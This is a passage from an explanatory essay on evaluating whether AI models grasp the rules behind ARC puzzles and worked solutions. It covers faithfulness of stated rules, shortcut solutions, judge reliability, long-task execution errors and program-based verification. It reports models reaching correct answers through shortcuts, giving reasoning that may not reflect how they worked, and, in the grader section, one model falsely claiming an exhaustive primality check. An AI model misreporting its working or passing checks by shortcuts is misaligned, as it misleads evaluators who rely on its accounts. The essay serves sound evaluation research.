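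Beger and colleagues also tested whether models depend on the digits more generally. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" and gave the public ARC puzzles to a newer model, GPT-5.2. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, its accuracy was 77% and 81% with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, it was about 23% in both runs with digits, but 17% and 13% with symbols. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the usual encoding.

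That seems likely, but it doesn't follow that GPT-5.2 was comparing colour codes as quantities. Grids of punctuation may be less familiar and harder to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a better test, because the grids would look just as familiar, but any coincidence in the numerical order would usually disappear.

### Whether the model used the rule it stated

Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid a model produced matched the one its stated rule would produce. After they excluded unclear rules and unusable grids, the two matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of input. They take this as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for how the models solved the puzzles.

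When a grid is correct, its agreement with the model's stated rule is only limited evidence that the model used that rule. A model could sort [2,6,3] and then describe its rule as moving the largest number to the end, which gives the same output. Agreement is stronger evidence when the grid is wrong. If a model states an unusual rule and produces exactly the wrong grid that the rule leads to, it probably used something like that rule. On text tasks, o3 gave 61 wrong grids alongside rules that were correct but unintended, so the high agreement rate is some evidence that it used the rules it stated.

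The 27% figure could be too low, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing might describe a shortcut in the terms a person would use. It could also be too high, since a model might represent the objects much as a person does but describe them as rows, columns and cell values because it received the grid in that form. In their rules, people did use words such as "shape" and "line" far more often than the models, which tended to use "cell" and "row".

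Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) gives several reasons to be cautious about judging a model's grasp of a rule from its chain of thought, the text it generates before answering. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In a separate study of openly available models, 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had very little effect on the answer. Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the ConceptARC study, told the magazine that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what goes on inside the model.

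Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, saying that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and thinks it more productive to discuss what models can do. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed acknowledged that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest systems. The experiments also concern the text before the answer, whereas the rules in the ConceptARC study were part of the answer. The experiments show that a model can do without meaningful reasoning text, but this does not establish that the rule it finally states is false.

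A tester can also compare the stated rule with the model's answers to other questions about the same puzzle. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues had models write their rule as a program and checked it against the inputs the models proposed for a given output. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the program and the inputs agreed in 71% to 87% of cases. On newly made puzzles, the rate was 62% for Claude 4.6 Opus, 32% for GPT-5.4, 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19% for Kimi K2.5.

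These lower figures don't show that the models misreported their rules. When the program is wrong, as it more often was on the new puzzles, disagreement isn't evidence of which rule the model used elsewhere. Agreement can mislead too, because a model may have just copied the output it was shown.

A stated rule may also describe only one attempt. In the ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test grids. The overall rates were stable, but the rule received the same grade in all three runs on only 54% to 56% of the grids. Inconsistent grading may explain some of this variation, but two runs received different grades about 30% of the time, roughly twice the rate at which two annotators disagreed about the same rule. Reporting how often a model states the intended rule is therefore safer than saying that it solves a particular puzzle in a particular way.

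### Whether an unusual rule is a mistake

Some rules that lower a model's score in this kind of study may be good ones. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever its method differs from a person's. They ask instead how far the method generalises. In their example, a model that adds by looking up memorised sums is not competent, because it cannot do a sum that is missing from its table, but a model that has learned a general procedure may be competent even if no person adds that way.

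Millière and Rathkopf also consider the objection that human thought is the only proper standard because it is the only undisputed example of reasoning with language. They accept human thought as a place to start looking, but not as a condition every competent system must meet, because evidence should settle whether a model has an ability. A definition that requires the mechanisms humans use would decide the question in advance.

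Beger and colleagues reasonably reply that people had taken high ARC scores as proof that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that unintended rules count against that claim even when they work. They agree that a non-human method can be an advantage, for example in finding patterns in protein sequences, but they think models will need to share people's abstractions for the two to understand each other. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if given digits instead of pictures.

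Both arguments seem right, but they concern different claims. The category "correct-unintended" is too broad for a tester who wants to know whether a model's rule will carry over to new inputs. For example, in a puzzle about "inside" and "outside", one of Gemini's rules turned magenta cells black if they touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The graders treated this as a substitute for the idea of containment, but "connected to the edge" is a sound definition of "outside" that would work for containers of any shape.

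The rest of Gemini's rule is less general. It names one colour, and it would leave the middle of a large magenta block untouched, because those cells touch only other magenta cells. We can't tell from the wording alone whether it counts as a shortcut, because that depends on which inputs the puzzle's author would accept.

Of o3's 363 correct grids on text, 76 came with correct-unintended rules and 23 with rules that failed on the demonstrations. An argument about non-human methods might justify counting some of the 76 as real passes, but not the 23. If we accept the grades and assume that o3 used the rules it stated, between 6% and 27% of its correct grids are false passes. People gave an incorrect rule for about 4% of their correct grids, or 5% after excluding the rules that nobody could classify, so almost the whole difference between o3 and people is in the disputed correct-unintended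 category.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of how newer models group these puzzles internally. They recorded the internal state of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a puzzle's demonstrations, then measured how often the states for two puzzles with the same label were closer together than the states for two with different labels. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time. It happened 73% of the time when the label was the required operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 65% of the time when it was the ConceptARC concept.

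The model's grouping was therefore meaningful, but it did not follow the benchmark's concepts closely. Mondorf and colleagues note that they have not shown that the model relies on this grouping to solve puzzles. We also don't know whether people would sort the same puzzles by concept unprompted.

The models whose rules Beger and colleagues graded are now at least a year and a half old. Mondorf and colleagues tested several newer ones, but scored only their grids. Across eight openly available models, accuracy averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on 1,600 new puzzles built around the same concepts. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 63% on the new set. Part of the gap could come from the models having seen the public puzzles during training, and part from the new puzzles being harder. No one has measured what share of current models' correct grids are false passes.

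### Grading the working behind an answer

The same two errors can occur in the many tests that ask for a worked solution to a problem instead of a rule inferred from examples. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied false passes among solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call a solution a hack if its answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the reasoning the problem was meant to test with a shortcut that does not establish the answer.

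Whether a technique counts as a shortcut depends on its role in the solution, since guessing and checking is sometimes a legitimate method. A grader checks whether the technique replaced the step the problem was testing, whether it avoided the ability in question or used it in another valid way, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that it fits some of the facts.

Two chemistry solutions, both with correct answers, illustrate the difference. In one, the model had to identify a metal salt. It derived an equation relating the masses of the salt's parts, tried iron, checked every condition in the problem, and used the equation to rule out other candidates. The other problem concerned a thallium salt. The model recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that it is 81% metal by mass. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), although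 that comparison was the point of the exercise.

Ren and colleagues report a measure they call derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of all problems with a solution that is both correct and not a hack:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = output accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers that are hacks)

They applied it to 3,528 solutions by eleven models. Hacks made up between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers, depending on the model.

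| Model | Output accuracy | Hacks among correct answers | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest output accuracy but falls behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro after the adjustment. The adjustment subtracts false passes but doesn't add back false fails, so a model gets no credit when it uses a sound method but makes an arithmetic error. The adjusted score therefore doesn't estimate how often a model used a sound method.

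Hacks were more common on difficult problems. They made up 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems, and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Ren and colleagues also tried to prevent hacks by making models state their planned derivation, label the important steps as derived or guessed, and give up if they could not solve the problem rigorously. On a set of hard problems, output accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while derivation-adjusted accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models gave up on 22.5% of the problems.

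They conclude that much of the lost score had come from shortcuts, since models able to derive those answers properly could have done so. In physics, derivation-adjusted accuracy also fell, from 26.7% to 20.9%, so the instruction apparently discouraged some sound solutions too.

One of their main examples of a hack is open to dispute. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues object that the model replaced a derivation from number theory with a search and confirmed only that the candidate gave the right product. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so that check proves the answer. The solution seems to pass the third of their tests, and whether it is a hack depends entirely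 on what kind of solution the problem's author wanted. A test author who would object to such a search should say so in the problem.

### How reliable the graders are

Reading thousands of solutions by hand takes a lot of work, so Ren and colleagues had a panel of three language models judge them by majority vote. No model judged its own solutions. To test the panel, they had specialists with doctorates label 300 solutions as hacked or clean. The panel agreed with the specialists 75.4% of the time. It flagged 63 of the 103 confirmed hacks (61%) and 32 of the 190 clean solutions (17%), so about a third of the solutions it flagged were clean. Only one specialist labelled each solution, so we don't know how often two specialists would have agreed.

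Because the panel missed more hacks than it invented, Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds. That doesn't follow from these figures alone. If the panel catches 61% of hacks and flags 17% of clean solutions, and a share *p* of the solutions are hacks, it will report a rate of

0.61*p* + 0.17(1 − *p*)

This is higher than *p* whenever *p* is below about 30%. If 10% of solutions were hacks, for instance, the panel would report 21%.

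The error rates were probably different in the full collection, because Ren and colleagues had deliberately filled the sample of 300 with solutions that an earlier judge had flagged, which brings in more borderline cases. On textbook problems, the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions, so it can't have been wrongly flagging 17% there. A separate calculation, which corrected an earlier single judge's results for this sampling, is better evidence of an undercount. It raised the estimated rate for the three strongest models from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. But these are averages over all solutions, so they don't guarantee that 8.2% is a minimum for Gemini's correct answers.

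A judge sometimes misses a hack because it accepts a claim that it should have recalculated. In one solution, a model said it had exhaustively checked that a number was prime. The judge accepted this, but the specialist did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. Checking each step for errors doesn't solve the problem either. A checker that did this missed 14.7% of hacks and flagged 53.0% of clean solutions for small slips. A numerical search can be free of errors and still avoid the reasoning that the problem was meant to test.

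A correct answer also makes a grader less likely to notice bad reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took sound solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping a valid answer. They shuffled or removed steps, left a necessary fact out of the problem, or replaced the argument with a circular one. GPT 5 gave less than full marks to 51.6% of the damaged solutions, and Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, to 83.4%. When the answer was also wrong, every model gave less than full marks at least 97% of the time.

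People recognised 74.5% of the damaged solutions, though they graded only the easier problems and did little better than chance when a step was missing. In some open models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal activity produced by the valid answer with activity from an invalid one. This often reversed the model's verdict, so the answer was influencing its judgement of the reasoning.

They also describe a case in which GPT 6 Astra gave full marks to a solution full of invented jargon, such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". The problem was to find the number of trucks in a collection of 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. Astra credited the solution with an equation that did not appear in it. The solution did include a statement in words that 20 is the number that completes the set of 60 when doubled to represent the cars, so a lenient human teacher might also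 have given it some credit. Grading instructions need to specify how much a solution may leave unstated.

This bias is easier to avoid with grid puzzles, because a grader can compare the model's stated rule with the demonstrations without seeing the model's output or knowing whether it was correct. Hiding the final answer of a mathematics solution helps less, because a capable judge can work out the answer.

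Grading errors also affect any figure for how often outputs and explanations mismatch. In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, one model attempted each of the 160 ConceptARC puzzles three times, and another judged only its reasoning. In 38% of the 480 attempts, the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, or the reverse. For o3 in the study by Beger and colleagues, the figure is 23% with text and 28% with images.

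The 38% figure is hard to use without knowing how it divides between the two kinds of mismatch. Accuracy would overstate the model's understanding by 38 points if every mismatch were a right answer with flawed reasoning, and understate it by 38 points if every mismatch were a wrong answer with sound reasoning. Mistakes by the judge would also inflate the figure. If the judge was wrong about a quarter of the attempts, roughly the rate at which Ren and colleagues' panel disagreed with specialists, a true mismatch of 26% would appear as 38%, assuming the judge's mistakes were unrelated to whether the answer was right.

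Model judges do worse still when plausible statements are hard to tell from correct ones. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a small model recommend the next step in 40 real cases from children's urology and explain why. Two physicians labelled the 305 segments of its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 90% of the segments the physicians considered sound, but flagged 41% of the others. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 43%, compared with 86% of the faulty steps in a set of mathematics solutions. The worst judge, Qwen3-30B, flagged 4%. The physicians counted hedged and partly true statements as problems, and a judge limited to a simple verdict on each segment could reasonably have accepted some of those.

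Kohli and colleagues also tried having the model decide only whether earlier statements supported a later one. A fixed procedure then traced each statement's support back to the facts of the case. Their best version flagged 64% of the problem segments but accepted only 53% of the sound ones. The published rates imply that the physicians accepted 160 of the 305 segments, or 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 75% and the new method 45%. The new method came closer to the physicians' total mainly because the sound segments it rejected partly offset the problem segments it accepted, so it would be a poor guide to whether any particular statement was sound.

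## Separating failure to find the rule from failure to see or carry it out

A model can state the intended rule and still give the wrong output, as o3 often did when it received ConceptARC puzzles as images. The model must read the input, find the rule and apply it, and a mistake at any of these stages leads to a wrong answer. A tester has to know which stage failed, because only a failure to find the rule counts against the claim that the model grasped it.

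### Testing each stage alone

The tester can take over the stages one at a time. The tester can replace a picture with a description that a person has checked, so the model doesn't have to read the picture, and can state the rule in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to find it. The tester can also take over most of the work of applying the rule by asking the model for a program and running it, so the model doesn't have to write out every step.

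Suppose a model gets 36 of 100 picture puzzles right. With checked descriptions of the pictures it gets 45 right, and with the descriptions and the rule it gets 90. Of the 64 original failures, 9 disappeared when the model no longer had to read the pictures, and another 45 when it no longer had to find the rule. The other 10 remained even though the model only had to apply a rule it was given. Supplying the rule without the descriptions would be less informative, because the model would no longer have to find the rule or read the demonstrations.

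The descriptions should not reveal the rule. "The numbers are 5, 9 and 2" is fine, but "the largest number, 9, is in the middle" reveals part of it. Coloured grids are harder to describe without doing this, because deciding which cells form an object can be a large part of finding the rule.

### How much of the failure is misreading

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate reading a puzzle from reasoning about it, using three sets of visual puzzles. Mini-ARC uses small ARC-style grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the model decides which of two groups a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the model sees which objects switch on a panel and answers questions about new combinations.

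In the ordinary test, a model solved each puzzle from the images. In the two-stage version, it first described each image separately, so that it couldn't base any description on a comparison between images. It then solved the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions.

| Puzzles | Model | Images only | With its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
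| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

GPT-4o scored 93% on ACRE from the images alone. The weaker LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.5% when it solved the puzzles using GPT-4o's descriptions. The better descriptions closed 85% of the gap between the two models.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on samples of puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. They attribute about 80% of failures to perception. Under this method, a misread puzzle counts as a perception failure even if the model would have failed to find the rule after reading the puzzle correctly.

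The Mini-ARC counts allow a fairer comparison. In a sample of 50 puzzles, GPT-4o read the demonstrations correctly in 12 when given only the images, and in 28 when also given descriptions. It then failed to find the rule in 4 of the 12 and 9 of the 28, about a third each time. The descriptions helped it read more puzzles without making it better at finding rules, which supports the main claim. But the same counts suggest that GPT-4o would have missed about a third of the rules even with perfect reading, and more if the puzzles it misread were also harder.

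Wang and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole improvement to perception. Their prompts directed the model to features that people notice, such as objects and shapes, which hinted at the kind of rule to look for. Writing the descriptions also gave the model more text to work with before it answered. GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are old models by now. Most published ARC scores come from grids given as text, so misread pictures can't explain the failures in those tests.

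### Why long answers fail

A model that has read the input and found the rule can still fail if applying the rule takes many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, then

probability of completing *n* steps = *p*ⁿ

A model that knows the rule and carries out each step with 99% accuracy completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. The other 63% of its attempts would be wrongly counted as failures to find the rule. At per-step accuracy *p*, the number of steps a model can complete with probability *s* is ln *s* / ln *p*, so it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%.

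*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested execution alone by giving models the plan and all the information they needed. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

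The model's accuracy per turn had fallen as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones, or with a chosen proportion of wrong ones. The more wrong answers a model's history contained, the worse it did on turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not get worse after a faulty history.

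The team then gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The longest list was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formula above puts accuracy per step at about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini. On lists of 2,000 words, it predicts scores of 81% for GPT-5 and 2% for Gemini, but Gemini's low score would not show that it had failed to grasp the instruction to add.

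The formula is only a rough guide. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three models on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts and found that a constant error rate fitted the results poorly. They propose that small errors build up in the model's attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of the text, until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. In one simple case of their formula, accuracy over *n* steps is 1 − exp(−*k*/*n*²), where *k* is a constant. Both formulas below are set to give 50% accuracy at 100 steps.

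| Steps | Constant error rate | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

Errors that build up gradually can look like a sudden collapse. Raju and Netrapalli report that a different assumption about how the errors grow fits about as well, so a good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause. A change of notation gives more direct evidence. When they had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit in a multiplication with its place, it outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

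### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, presented models' failures on long puzzles as evidence of a limit on reasoning. It tested models on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

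A simulator checked every move, and any illegal move made the attempt a failure. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop "generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond that point. The prompts explained how each puzzle works, so the models did not have to infer a rule from demonstrations, as they do in ARC.

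Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models had run out of room to write, but this doesn't explain the failures at the sizes that matter. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early, since some outputs included explicit statements of this. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and a choice to stop early doesn't explain a wrong move. They have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

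Lawsen was right that some items were unsolvable. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three, but the study had counted these items as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable items too, and replied that their models had mostly failed starting at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

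Not every model of the time failed this way. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the puzzle. The model had little trouble with three pairs, and it solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The large puzzle is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. The solution still takes almost 200 crossings, so length alone did not make the model fail when each move was easy to choose. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, which has few valid solutions.

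Lawsen also argued that small errors compound. Shojaee and colleagues responded by running DeepSeek-R1 so that it always output its most likely next token, which removes randomness. It still failed at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with randomness. This shows that random choice was not the main cause of the failures, but errors can still compound if the most likely token is sometimes wrong.

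The early mistakes also fit Lawsen's argument. If a model has an even chance of making a mistake by move 45, it gets about 98.5% of its moves right, and it would complete 255 moves without a mistake only 2% of the time. But a constant error rate can't fully explain the results. At that accuracy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have solved only 62% of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. It solved nearly all of them, so its moves must have been less reliable on the larger puzzles.

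Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution method in the prompt, and the models did no better. If the models had been failing because they couldn't find the method, supplying it should have helped, so the result suggests they had trouble carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues instead read the result as further evidence of a reasoning limit. Raju and Netrapalli saw the same decline after giving models a direct rule for choosing each Tower of Hanoi move.

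The test was weaker for Checker Jumping, in which the solver swaps two rows of pieces, because the method in the prompt was a trial-and-error search and the models still had to discover which moves worked. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better design for both puzzles. The prompt gives the optimal strategy, and the model must write down the position after each move, so a tester can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the pieces.

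Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen gives no exact figures and says there were too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data. A recalled program doesn't show that a model worked out the method, but it does make it hard to argue that the models failed on the long version because they didn't know the method. The objection matters less for a hidden rule that a test author has just made up, since no textbook contains a program for it.

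In two later experiments, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the puzzle into smaller parts. In the first, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still failed from about eight disks, so the length of the output was not the cause. They conclude that part of the problem lies in the model's reasoning, although one bad move in any request still ruined the attempt. In the second, two copies of the model took turns. They struggled with as few as four disks and often repeated cycles of legal moves, which looks more like losing track of the plan than making a mistake in carrying it out.

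*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that gives each move to a separate agent and collects answers until one leads by a set number of votes. It solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. Voting can achieve this even when individual agents make mistakes. If each vote is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and the wrong votes all agree, requiring a four-vote lead selects the wrong move about once in 96 million moves. The whole solution then succeeds about 99% of the time. The result shows that models can choose each move correctly, but they relied on the surrounding system to divide up the task and outvote mistakes.

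The evidence supports a narrower claim than Apple's. These models could not reliably carry out a few hundred dependent moves on their own, and in the Tower of Hanoi, ignorance of the method was probably not the cause.

### Stating a hidden rule and acting on it

Hero's Journey, a benchmark by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), tests both abilities on rules that the model must infer. In a text adventure, a warrior must defeat a guardian. The guardian's class and role determine which weapon will work, or which extra action the warrior must take and when. The model is given records of earlier quests, including some that follow no rule, and then has to travel, buy a weapon and fight in the right order.

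A language model grades the written rule, and the grades are scaled so that 1 is correct and 0.5 is partly correct. The score for acting multiplies the share of completed quests by an efficiency score. If there are *n* options and the model succeeds on attempt *t*, its efficiency is

(*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

Success on the first attempt scores 1, and success on the last possible attempt scores 0. Each cell below gives the score for stating the rule, then the score for acting on it.

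| Hidden rule | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class sets the weapon's size, role sets its colour | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.60 / 0.93 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Class sets the size, but one role always needs the same weapon | 0.42 / 0.70 | 0.42 / 0.83 | 0.00 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.78 |
| Class sets the extra action, role sets its timing | 0.42 / 0.03 | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

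The human figures are rough because there were only seven participants. The correlation between the two scores was 0.85 for humans and 0.54 for models. Gemini never got the rule in the second row even partly right, yet it scored 0.60 when acting.

Some of that success needs no rule at all. A warrior who tries all *n* weapons in random order has an average efficiency of

(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) / (*n* − 1)

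With the four weapons in the second row, this comes to 0.36, so Gemini beat chance, but by less than its score suggests. For another rule, in which the guardian's class decides whether its role sets the weapon's size or its colour, trying the six possible weapons at random would score 0.29, and the six models scored between 0.23 and 0.38. Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying the number of records. On this rule, the models' scores followed the odds of succeeding by picking a weapon already seen in the records, and even fell as the records revealed more of the rule.

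Zheng and colleagues also asked two models to name the right weapon or process directly, without playing through the quest. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on these questions was 0.10 higher than its acting score for weapon rules and 0.27 higher for rules about actions. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy was 0.20 higher for weapon rules but 0.11 lower for rules about actions. They attribute the positive gaps to the difficulty of carrying out a quest.

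That is plausible, but the two scores measure different things. A direct question allows one answer, while a quest allows several attempts and deducts marks for extra ones. A model that always picks the wrong weapon first and the right one second would score zero on the direct questions and 0.33 on quests with four weapons. It would be fairer to compare the direct-question score with the share of quests that the model completes on its first attempt.

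### When a stated rule is not enough

Dividing a task into stages can also make it too easy to excuse a model. Almost any wrong answer could be a slip in applying the rule, so a tester who accepts that explanation needs evidence for it. If a model has the rule but makes slips, it should do well on short inputs and worse on long ones, and its results on the long ones should improve when a program carries out the steps.

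A model that reliably moves the largest number to the end of a five-number list, but drops a number from a list of 200, probably knows the rule. Reciting the rule is very weak evidence of knowing it if the model gets [5,9,2] wrong when the list is given as text. The model may have produced a familiar phrase that fits the demonstrations without knowing what it requires. A correct program is also limited evidence if the model gets simple questions about the same rule wrong.

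GPT-OSS-120B's result in the last row of the table is hard to explain as a series of slips. Each of those quests takes five actions. A model that knew the rule and had one attempt per quest would have to get about half of its actions wrong to finish only 3% of the quests. These models had up to four attempts, so the error rate would have to be even higher. GPT-OSS-120B's written rules scored below "partly correct" on average, so it may not have found the rule.

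Before running a test, its author should choose a few short inputs that the model must get right before a stated rule counts in its favour. The author should report false fails alongside output accuracy, but not add them to it, because anyone relying on the model's outputs will still receive the wrong ones.

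## Running the model's rule on new cases

If a model writes its rule as a program, a tester can run that program on far more inputs than a few chosen ones.

The model sees the demonstrations and writes a program for the rule. The tester needs two other programs to check it. A generator draws new inputs for the rule, and a verifier applies the intended rule to any input, so its output replaces the stored reference answer. The tester runs the model's program and the verifier on the same new inputs and compares the results. Usually the model's program passes only if it matches the verifier's output on every input.

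A wrong program can still pass by luck. If it disagrees with the verifier on a share *d* of the inputs that the generator can draw, then

chance of passing *m* random inputs = (1 − *d*)ᵐ

For example, the rule might be to move the largest number in a list to the end. A generator that draws three different numbers from 1 to 9 can produce 504 different lists.

| Program | Lists it gets wrong | Chance of passing 10 lists | Chance of passing 300 lists |
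|---|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | 252 | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| Move numbers above 7 to the end | 175 | 1.4% | almost 0 |
| Intended rule, but leave [7,1,4] unchanged | 1 | 98% | 55% |

Ten lists are enough to catch the first two programs. To catch the third, the tester can run it on all 504 lists. Testing every input isn't possible with large coloured grids, where passing random tests only limits how often the program can be wrong. A program that has passed 300 random inputs probably fails on fewer than 1% of the inputs the generator can draw.

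In one of the tasks in *PotARCin*, a model writes a Python program that must give the right grid for the demonstrations, the original test input and about 300 generated pairs. On the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, 57% to 79% of programs passed, depending on the model. For 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed, Beger and colleagues ran its programs on up to 10,000 more inputs, and no program failed. So about 300 inputs seem to be enough, at least for puzzles the model handles well.

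Asking for a program introduces a new kind of false fail, in which the model knows the rule but writes faulty code. Of the programs that failed on these puzzles, 4% did not load, 12% failed only by crashing, and 84% returned at least one wrong grid. Beger and colleagues conclude that most failures come from formalising the wrong rule, but an ordinary bug, such as counting positions from one instead of zero, also produces wrong grids. A tester who also asks for the rule in words can check whether the program follows it.

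### Checking the generator and the verifier

A faulty verifier marks correct programs wrong, so it needs testing first. Beger and colleagues collected candidate verifiers from an earlier project and from a contest for the shortest programs that solve ARC puzzles. They kept a candidate only if it gave the right output for all the original examples, about 250 stored pairs, and 50 freshly generated pairs. This left at least one verifier for 394 of the 400 puzzles, and they wrote verifiers for the other six.

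A verifier can follow a shortcut rule just as a model can, and Beger and colleagues found candidates that implemented a close variant of the intended rule. A second verifier, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, helps expose this. For example, two people might each write a verifier for the number-list rule. Given [9,5,9], one program moves the first 9 and returns [5,9,9], while the other moves the last 9 and returns [9,5,9]. Both programs follow the rule as stated, which doesn't cover ties. The author has to decide how the rule handles ties or stop the generator from drawing repeated numbers.

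Generators can produce invalid pairs. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) presents RE-ARC, a set of generators and verifiers for the 400 public training puzzles. Each generator produces an input and its output, and Hodel keeps the pair only if the verifier turns that input into the same output. This filter misses any mistake that the two programs share. Hodel also lists 11 exceptions. For five puzzles, the original examples contained errors or the generalised rule differs slightly, and for six, the verifier fails on one original example.

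A generator can also be too narrow. If a puzzle includes boxes with holes and the generator draws only solid ones, a program that ignores holes will pass. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) guards against this in a second set of generators for the same puzzles. Each generator accepts settings such as the position and size of every box, and Moffitt worked out by hand the settings that reproduce every original example. This proves that the generators can draw the kinds of cases found in the original examples, but not that they draw them often.

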